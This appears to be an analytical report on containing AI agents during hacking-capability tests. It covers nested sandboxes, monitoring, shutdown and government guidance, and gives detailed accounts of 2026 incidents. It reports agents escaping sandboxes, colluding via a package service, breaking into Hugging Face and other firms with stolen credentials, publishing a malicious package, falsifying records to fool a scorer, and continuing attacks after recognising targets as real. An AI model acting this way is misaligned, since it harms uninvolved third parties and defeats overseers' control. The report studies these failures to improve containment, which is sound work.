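A capability test may require the evaluator to switch off a model's refusals. Lu allows for this by nesting one boundary inside another. The inner sandbox contains the agent under test, any agents that help to run the test, and the test machines. The supervisors, fixed controls, monitor and stored records are outside the inner sandbox but within the outer boundary. The evaluator can relax safeguards in the inner sandbox because the outer boundary stays in force. Lu treats the helper agents as untrusted too, and neither they nor the agent under test may change or bypass the controls around them.

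If the Tallowmere agent breaks out of its container and the containment is nested, it arrives in another closed environment. The evaluator may want to let it continue for a while to see whether it looks for another way out or recruits a second agent. Lu allows this, but the activity must stop once it could affect real systems or people, exceeds the agreed limits or becomes too hard to monitor.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for training and testing, in which a sandbox restricts the model's privileges, the work runs inside a virtual machine, and network perimeters cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet.

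A second layer of containment adds less protection if it would fail for the same reason as the first. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of two layers, and the chances are independent, it gets through both about once in a hundred attempts. If both layers rely on the same faulty software, as two products built on the same code might, it may get through both once in ten attempts.

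### Easy checks and hard ones

The outer boundary has to hold against an agent that nobody fully understands. Lu relies on the idea that checking a condition is easier than solving a task. Conventional controls use fixed rules to check narrow, well-specified conditions, while Lu leaves questions of context to supervisors, who may be people, AI systems or both.

Lu wants both fixed rules and supervisors, and she explains why with the example of an agent that uploads a message to a shared package service. If the agent has permission to use the tool, a fixed rule lets the upload through. A supervisor sees the request together with the task, the permissions and the history of the run, and may notice what the upload is for. Lu recommends several supervisors that use different models, evidence or methods. The supervisors can still all rely on the same wrong information, so their agreement does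 not prove that an action is safe. Each extra review also takes time.

Covert messages are hard to check for, but even a condition that is easy to check can be hard to enforce. A rule that permits two addresses and refuses the rest fits on one line, and anyone can see whether it is right. But the software that enforces it may be long and complicated, and an agent that finds a flaw in that software can bypass the rule, however clear it is. Engineers then have to find such flaws before the agent does, and Lu's asymmetry doesn't help them do this. It helps them most when the enforcement is as simple as the rule, as with an unplugged cable.

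### Testing the controls themselves

A configuration file shows the intended network, but the actual one may differ, so Lu wants an independent verifier to establish whether each control works. In the Tallowmere test, a separate program could try to reach an outside address from the agent's container before the run begins, and block the run if it succeeds. This would catch the mistake described earlier, in which adding a second container restores internet access. Even a perfect result covers only the conditions checked, so the verifier has to repeat the check whenever somebody changes the relevant settings. Neither the agents nor the software under examination may alter the verifier's criteria or records.

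The evaluator also needs records that make sense months later. *SC Media*'s commentary raises the possibility that a testing company discovers after three months that it had set up an environment incorrectly. Its customers will want to know whether their own runs used the faulty version, and the company can tell them only if it recorded each run's configuration.

The three US agencies advise using both people and AI systems to test controls by attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming. They say testers should use AI systems for red-teaming only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, since these systems may also act unexpectedly.

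### Monitoring from outside

Monitoring has to record what the agent does without changing what the agent sees. In Lu's design, records of commands and network traffic flow out through a one-way channel. The monitor never queries the agent, changes the agent's inputs or writes findings anywhere the agent can read. An agent may still guess that it is being monitored, so the other controls have to work even if it tries to evade the monitor.

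According to the National Law Review's summary of the agencies' ten practices, testers should monitor the model, the harness, the host and the network, and plant "canaries" to catch agents that have left their intended boundaries. A canary is a decoy, such as a file that no part of the test needs to open. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

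OpenAI monitors its models in several stages, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Automatic probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read whole transcripts and decide whether to alert a person. When OpenAI replayed its record of the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into another company's systems. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after studying the same incident, so a real case in September is better evidence. In that case, the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised connection within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Monitoring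 can shorten a failure of the boundary without preventing it, and the model had still reached the internet.

Leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read, according to METR's president, Chris Painter, in Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Security specialists told Johnson that they favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

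### Stopping the agent and its work

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises anyone who runs an agent to be able to "pull the plug" at once, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. That may not be enough in a test, because by the time the evaluator stops the Tallowmere agent, it may have started a password-guessing program, scheduled a job for midnight or handed part of the task to a second agent, all of which can continue without it. Lu points out that stopping an agent could even trigger a program designed to act when the agent's regular signal stops.

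She therefore proposes a coordinated shutdown. During the test, the environment records everything each agent starts or delegates in a log the agents can't alter. When a stopping condition is met, a controller uses the log to cancel running and scheduled work, revoke access and disable saved instructions that could restart the activity. Before it stops the agent, the controller has to disable any task set to run when a signal is lost. The independent verifier then checks for anything still running. If the log is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well.

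Tests also need a limit on how long an alert can go unexplained. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent can issue many commands in that time, so the rule makes sense only if the boundary holds in the meantime. Monitors can also fail, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the US agencies want shutdown policies to cover that case.

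### The ten practices

The agencies published their advice on 16 October, after the summer's incidents at several AI companies. The advice covers preparation and recovery as well as the boundary.

| Stage | Practice | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit access to what the task needs, and automate the response to foreseeable events |
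| Prepare | 2. Build organisational readiness | Hold drills, bring in outside auditors, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define each agent's boundary and watch every layer |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Red-team the monitors and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, and have people check the key facts |
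| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the affected run, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials they accessed |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified copies, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify every party whose systems the agent exploited, even if it was not the final target |
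| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of a task or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if no outsider is affected. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent follows malicious text planted on a web page. A near-miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

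An agent that breaks out of its container to look for the Tallowmere answer key would probably count, even if it never reached a system outside the evaluator's building. The accidental attack on the real system that shares Tallowmere's name is harder to classify, because the evaluator told the agent to break into Tallowmere and it attacked a machine with that name. The machine's owner has certainly suffered a cybersecurity incident, but whether the agent did anything it wasn't told to do depends on how clearly its instructions set the scope. This may be why the agencies ask for clear instructions as well as technical controls.

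The practices are voluntary, and some of the strictest are qualified by "where possible". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The Australian guidance, published on 12 November, is specifically for tests of cyber capabilities and similar high-risk work. ASD asks testers to work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns.

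*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after an incident in one of its tests, Britain's AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation activity.

### Is good isolation enough?

Some engineers think the recent failures show only that companies built their sandboxes badly. Commenters on Schneier's post argue that testers used the wrong tools, and that virtual machines were never meant to hold an attacker. Green, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, gives evidence for this view. In late May, before the July incident, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on an unauthorised message board and did nothing. When the company later rebuilt the affected machine, it did not fix a known flaw.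 Neither mistake shows a limit to what good isolation can do.

Green also reports that the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about and so could not have repaired. OpenAI has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. Its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, says in Mint's *When AI goes rogue* that the measures announced in August are "by no means sufficient" because the models are improving so quickly. The company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and gives more weight to the model's own conduct as the model gains access to the outside world.

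If a test were physically disconnected from the internet, its containment would no longer depend on most of the network software, but disconnection is expensive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said cutting data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments and need many different resources to do so. These practical objections apply less to a single dangerous test than to a company's whole research programme. But even for a small test, the model usually runs on its developer's servers, so an outside evaluator can't disconnect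 everything without first bringing a copy of the model into the disconnected environment.

OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, giving them a stored copy of the web behind network perimeters that still depend on software. After a model got past this arrangement in September, the company paused training and set agents to look for other weaknesses. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, it said the agents found previously unknown flaws and ways out of virtual machines, but no way onto the internet that they could both use easily and hide from its monitors. This is a good result, but it reflects isolation and monitoring together, and it doesn't rule out a route that was hard to use or easy to notice. The company also tested the boundary with its own models at one point in time, so a more capable model could do better against it. OpenAI has set aside computing power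 to repeat the attacks continuously and now includes the results in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and testing can go ahead.

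## Tests that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against computers whose owners had no part in the test. OpenAI's agents broke through the isolation meant to contain them. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that the evaluators believed was closed, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Such incidents can indicate a badly built test, a badly behaved model or both, and the evidence suggests different causes for different incidents.

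### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

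Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that each agent had instructions to exploit one specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents were also supposed to have no contact with one another.

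Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI's figure is lower. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The developers' estimate may be too high, or models may have reached some of the answers that OpenAI counted as correct without using the specified flaw.

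Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on the package service that their sandboxes shared, the weak point described in the previous section. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks mentioned there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as a solved one.

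According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a cheat within four hours that worked for every task. They could have passed by submitting the flags it gave them. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a second check would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to deceive it.

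The agents targeted Hugging Face to find private files that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a machine rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and stored files in an exposed account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

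The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Some experiments would probably ruin the run of any agent that tried them, so the same agent had others recruit agents with little of their budget left. The recruits often agreed because the results would help the other agents.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which agents had by then also broken into. Staff investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it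 had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its connection to the intrusion on 21 July, 13 days after agents in these tests had reached the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes on the package service since May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the route they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

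After the July attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 25 July the company had stopped training and using the research model and all models derived from it. It removed the package service from the test environment and made the isolation and monitoring changes described in the previous section. It is also changing how it trains models to discourage them from exploiting weaknesses in their tasks.

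### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model broke into live systems, at three organisations in total. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic had run with the company Irregular to measure hacking ability. The agent was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and was given no limits on where it could look for the flag. The test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

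The most serious case closely resembles the imaginary accident at Tallowmere Freight. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a live domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because it expected a fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

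An internal research model attacked the third organisation, a company. The model couldn't reach its fictional target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into the company's web application.

None of these attacks needed sophisticated methods. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest run was in April.

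Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts. The company came across them in August while collecting material for METR's ongoing independent review, and found a fourth incident. According to SecurityWeek, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during another cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026, seven months before anyone at Anthropic knew.

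Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the original count is not a firm basis for a rate. It excludes any failed attacks on live systems, and the search missed one batch of transcripts. Anthropic has since promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on the companies that build its tests. OpenAI had a similar failure in the test described earlier, in which a model attacked a real website after being told that it was offline.

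### AISI's 122 runs

AISI gave its agents an open internet connection to learn what models could do under deliberately permissive conditions, including whether criminals could misuse them for cyberattacks. It had also disabled some safety filters for the same reason, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI later named five factors that might have contributed to what happened, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One was that nobody had told the agents explicitly what they must not do on the internet.

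The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In a passage quoted by Willison, AISI writes that the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and, according to Cyber Daily, opened an investigation within an hour. It then ended the tests and made the changes described in the previous section.

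Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, which gives a rough rate of 8.2%. The sample is small, so the underlying rate is uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. If each run had an independent 8.2% chance of an unsanctioned action, the probability of at least one such action in 50 runs would be 1 − 0.918^50, or about 99%. At a rate of 4.5%, it would still be about 90%.

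The runs were probably not independent, though. AISI's announcement refers to one challenge and its technical paper to two, but in both accounts the agents faced the same few obstacles repeatedly. If something in a challenge pushes agents to look outside the test environment, it does so in every run. Suppose that half of all challenges led to unsanctioned actions in 16.4% of runs and the other half never did. The average would still be 8.2%, but an evaluator who picked one challenge at random and ran it 50 times would see an incident only about half the time. The interval also assumes independence, so it understates the uncertainty.

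The runs were also not typical. AISI had removed filters, allowed internet access and set no explicit limits, and few users would combine all three. The 122 runs also come from the evaluation that went wrong. If AISI ran other tests with internet access without trouble, the rate across all of them would be lower. One model took nearly all the actions, so 8.2% is an average over models that may behave very differently and is a poor forecast for any one of them.

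AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, by agents it had connected to the internet. Anthropic counted break-ins by agents that had been told they were offline and that, in most runs, never attacked anyone outside. Neither figure estimates how often a released model would attack a stranger in ordinary use. Given the 99% figure, though, anyone planning a long series of permissive, internet-connected tests should expect an incident and arrange in advance to contain it.

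### What the agents took to be real

It is a worse sign if an agent attacks a server it knows is live than if it attacks one it mistakes for part of a simulation. Transcripts help distinguish the two cases because they include the reasoning a model writes as it works, although that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI's models had not known they were hacking Hugging Face and might not even have thought of their work as cheating. METR's later reading of the transcripts contradicts this. Its investigators searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood what they were doing. Agents often wrote that the behaviour was unintended, and the investigators found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

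Some agents had misgivings about the attack, but these rarely changed what the agents did. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, one of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

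This evidence has weaknesses. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read it. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That bias would tend to make the agents look more innocent, so it can't easily explain the finding that they knew they were out of bounds. About 7% of the transcripts also contain records that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw only rare, weak signs that they wanted to deceive people.

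Evaluators had given Anthropic's models a false belief, and each model responded differently to evidence against it. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but it did not stop. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The internal research model assumed for most of its run that the machines it reached were simulated. It then noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and ended its attack.

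Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was fake. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the machines' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. It never reconsidered, and when automatic scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

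By then the model had collected a good deal of evidence that it was not in a simulation. It needed an account to publish the package, the account required an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways of raising money to buy a number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. Few simulations would include phone companies and a way to pay them. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation, and says the model's conduct fell short regardless of what it believed.

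The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* describes a follow-up experiment in which researchers edited a test transcript to make the possibility of real harm clearer. The model recognised the possibility and kept attacking. This suggests that its false belief was less important than it had seemed, because the edit should have stopped the model if it had attacked only because it was sure that nothing was real.

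The published accounts reveal less about what AISI's agents believed. AISI describes their actions as directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which doesn't establish whether the agents thought these targets were real. The evaluators had deliberately given the agents a working connection, so the agents had less reason to think that everything they reached was simulated. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as finding "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" of a severity it had not anticipated. An agent may also deceive people it believes are simulated, so these signs don't show whether AISI's agents thought the people were real.

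### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, and Anthropic had not seen any model pursue a goal of its own. Its models had tried to capture the flag, as instructed, in an environment that their evaluators had described incorrectly.

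OpenAI judged its own models more harshly, calling their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

The two explanations are compatible, because an incident required both a way out of the test and an agent that took it. For each incident, it helps to ask what a better test would have prevented, and what a better-behaved agent would have prevented in the same test.

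| Incident | With a better test | With a better-behaved agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Sound isolation would have prevented it, and solvable tasks would have removed much of the motive | The agents would have stayed out of a system they knew was out of bounds |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the shared name | A closed network would have prevented it | The attack would probably have begun, but ended when the model recognised a real company |
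| Mythos 5 and the software package | A closed network would have prevented it | The model would have checked its belief before publishing, and probably stopped |
| Anthropic's research model and the web application | A closed network would have prevented it | The model might have realised sooner, but it did stop |
| AISI's connected runs | Explicit limits and a short list of permitted sites would have made it less likely | The agents would not have acted against outsiders without permission |

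Anthropic's July judgement fits its research model best. That model acted on false information and stopped when it worked out the truth, although it had already broken in. The judgement fits Opus 4.7 only until the model recognised that the company was real. Mythos 5 is a mixed case because the evaluators supplied the false belief and the model defended it with poor arguments.

The attack on Hugging Face fits misaligned behaviour much better. The instructions ruled out other approaches, and agents wrote that they had no authority for what they were doing. The impossible tasks help to explain why they looked for a way round, but being set an impossible task did not entitle them to attack Hugging Face. Repairing the test had also once failed to stop the behaviour, when OpenAI closed one route at the beginning of July and agents soon found another.

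AISI's incident supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Nothing was misconfigured, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats it separately from the company's own incidents. Still, the agents had a hacking task, an open connection and no list of prohibitions. The evaluators could reasonably expect the agents to know without a list that they may not attack strangers, but had not tested this.

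The OpenAI incident provides some evidence about the models people use, although a research prototype ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of them used stolen access to read private data. GPT-5.6 Sol was also responsible for two of the actions in AISI's tests, which a different team had designed.

OpenAI's investigation also suggests that faulty environments can produce misaligned models. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on linked files the agent could not open. The agent worked on it for a long time and eventually tried to break into the package service to reach the internet. That attempt failed, but others like it earned rewards. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could not see. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden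 original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

If this account is right, a fault in a training environment can later appear as a disposition in the model, and fixing the environment does not remove what the model has already learned. Anthropic has moved toward this view. In its September reassessment, it said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour and was expanding its alignment training. It also said that its newer models show less biased reasoning, but that it does not know exactly what causes the problem.

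After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task, first with the bare instructions it uses for research models and then with the harness and standing instructions from ChatGPT. With the ChatGPT set-up, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence that much of the behaviour depends on the conditions of the test, though OpenAI calls some of the results preliminary and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

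Even a hundredfold reduction in unsanctioned actions may not be enough when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in its July tests. If AISI's rate of 8.2% fell by that factor, about one run in 1,220 would still involve an unsanctioned action, and OpenAI could expect more than a dozen such runs.

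## The comparison with testing drugs on animals before people

After a sandbox test, a developer has to decide whether to let the agent work on live systems. Drug companies have faced a similar decision for most of a century, judging from a compound's effects in animals whether to give it to people. Writers on AI safety often make this comparison. It is useful partly because drug testing has a long record of how often results in animals predicted results in people, which sandbox testing doesn't yet have for agents and live systems.

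### From animals to people

A company usually tests a new compound on cells and then on animals, typically a rodent and a larger species such as a dog or a monkey. It looks for which organs the compound damages and at what dose the damage starts, and it sets a far lower dose for the first people to take the drug. In phase 1 of the human trials, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug while researchers watch for harm. In phase 2, researchers give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 is usually a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which of several hundred or several thousand patients get the new drug and which get a placebo or an older treatment. Doctors and manufacturers keep reporting side effects after approval, because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 20,000.

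American law came to require animal tests before human ones after two disasters. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent without first testing it on animals, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe, though not that it worked, as Ford recounts in *A Shift from Animal Testing*. The second disaster was thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and companies have since had to submit data from at least two animal species before they test a drug on people.

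Research ethics also puts animal tests before human ones. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and their judgment listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments on people. The first condition of this Nuremberg Code is the subject's voluntary consent. The third is that the experiment should build on animal results and on knowledge of the disease. The two conditions support each other, since nobody can sensibly consent to a completely unknown risk. But *The Nuremberg Code subverts human health and safety by requiring animal modeling* argues that the animal requirement endangers people because animal tests predict human reactions poorly.

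### Two comparisons that share a mouse

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, describes a "lab mice problem". Karnofsky worried about AI systems that deceive and manipulate their supervisors, but the systems of the time could barely do this. He compared studying those early systems to learning human medicine from experiments on mice alone. He therefore wanted researchers to develop "better model organisms", AI systems that show early versions of the dangerous behaviour, and he thought it worth training some for the purpose. He suggested, for example, a coding system that learns to write programs that look harmless to an inspector but do something unexpected when they run.

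Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary, and it has partly passed. In OpenAI's July tests, hundreds of agents tried for days to get past a check on their work by deception, though nobody had set out to make them deceptive. Researchers now have deceptive models to study, but they still have to guess how far their findings will apply to more capable future models.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities that researchers from 11 countries helped to draw up. It compares model organisms in AI research to mice in which medical researchers have induced a disease to try out treatments. For example, an AI researcher might build a model with a hidden "backdoor", which makes it misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, and then check whether a safety method can find the fault. The paper also compares field tests of AI systems to clinical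 drug trials, which start small and controlled and then widen to uncover new side effects.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that medicine requires tests before the first human trial to protect vulnerable patients, and that aircraft designers use simulations for a similar reason. They want AI evaluation to track real risks in the same way and to continue after release. Their example of evaluation after release is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which came to light through a database of reports on people who had received COVID-19 vaccines. The finding led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

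These writers are making two separate comparisons, with different things in the role of the animal.

| | Sandbox testing | Model-organism research |
|---|---|---|
| In the role of the drug | The agent under test | A safety method, such as a way of finding backdoors |
| In the role of the animal | The simulated environment | A simpler AI system, sometimes with a planted fault |
| In the role of the patient | The live systems and people the agent will meet | A more capable AI system |
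| What researchers want to know | Whether the agent will do harm outside | Whether the method will still work |

Progress in making test models more representative of future ones does little to make test environments more realistic, and vice versa. Better model organisms don't make an imitation server more realistic, and a perfect copy of the internet would not show whether a backdoor detector will work on next year's models.

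*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) follows the phases of clinical trials unusually closely, though for AI tools that defend computer networks rather than for agents. It proposes a review of the tool's design with small tests, then a controlled test with some simulated parts, then a large test in conditions that mimic a working network, and finally monitored use with the possibility of a recall. Its counterpart to the placebo is a decoy computer with a realistic configuration and no defences. Researchers could put decoys on a live network beside protected machines and compare how the two fare, but the team had not yet run such a trial. A malware detector suits this approach well because it does one job and is not expected to try to escape the test environment.

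### How an agent differs from a drug

Testing agents in simulation before the real world serves the same purpose as testing drugs on animals before people. It protects the people who would be harmed, and it reveals crude failures where they do little damage. The case for this order is stronger for agents in one respect, because volunteers in a phase 1 trial have agreed to take part, whereas the owners of the computers that agents attacked in 2026 had not. The main moral objection to animal testing also doesn't apply, because a simulated server can't suffer.

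The comparison is much weaker for behaviour, because an agent may recognise a test and act differently in it, while a compound has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. In drug trials, only the patients and doctors may act differently if they know who received the placebo, so researchers hide this from them.

An AI agent may look for a way out of its test environment, but a drug won't. A toxicology laboratory therefore has to contain its animals but doesn't have to guard against the drug trying to escape. A drug also can't change its approach, so if a given dose leaves the livers of a large group of rats unharmed, the same dose will probably leave the next group unharmed too. An agent that fails to break into a server may succeed an hour later by another route, or a month later with a better harness.

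Developers also routinely change an agent's model, tools and standing instructions after release. An altered molecule is a new drug that needs its own tests, but it isn't obvious which changes to an agent should require restarting its tests. Weidinger and colleagues add that developers design generative AI for open-ended use, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some risks develop only through long relationships with users. All three make it harder to decide what a test should measure.

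Animal tests and sandbox tests also differ in why their results might carry over. Mice and people share ancestors and, by Ford's figure, roughly 90% of their genome. A mouse's liver therefore resembles a human one in many ways that no toxicologist had to know about, whereas an imitation server resembles a real one only in the ways its designer thought to copy. But an evaluator can also install the same software that companies run, while a toxicologist can't give a mouse an exact copy of a human liver. A sandbox can therefore be a much worse or much better stand-in than a mouse, depending on how the evaluator built it.

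### Is a dangerous pathogen a better comparison?

Drug testing offers little guidance on containment because toxicologists have little to contain. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses and bacteria offer more, because an escaped organism can infect people who had no part in the work and keep spreading on its own. These laboratories use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. For the most dangerous, at biosafety level 4, staff work in sealed suits or at sealed cabinets, the air pressure inside is kept lower than outside so that leaks run inward, and filters and sterilisers treat whatever leaves the building.

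These precautions sometimes fail for mundane reasons. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle near Pirbright in southern England, where a public institute and a private vaccine company worked on the virus at the same site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains that none of the organisations on the site had taken responsibility for maintaining. The open connection in Anthropic's tests similarly resulted from a misunderstanding between two companies.

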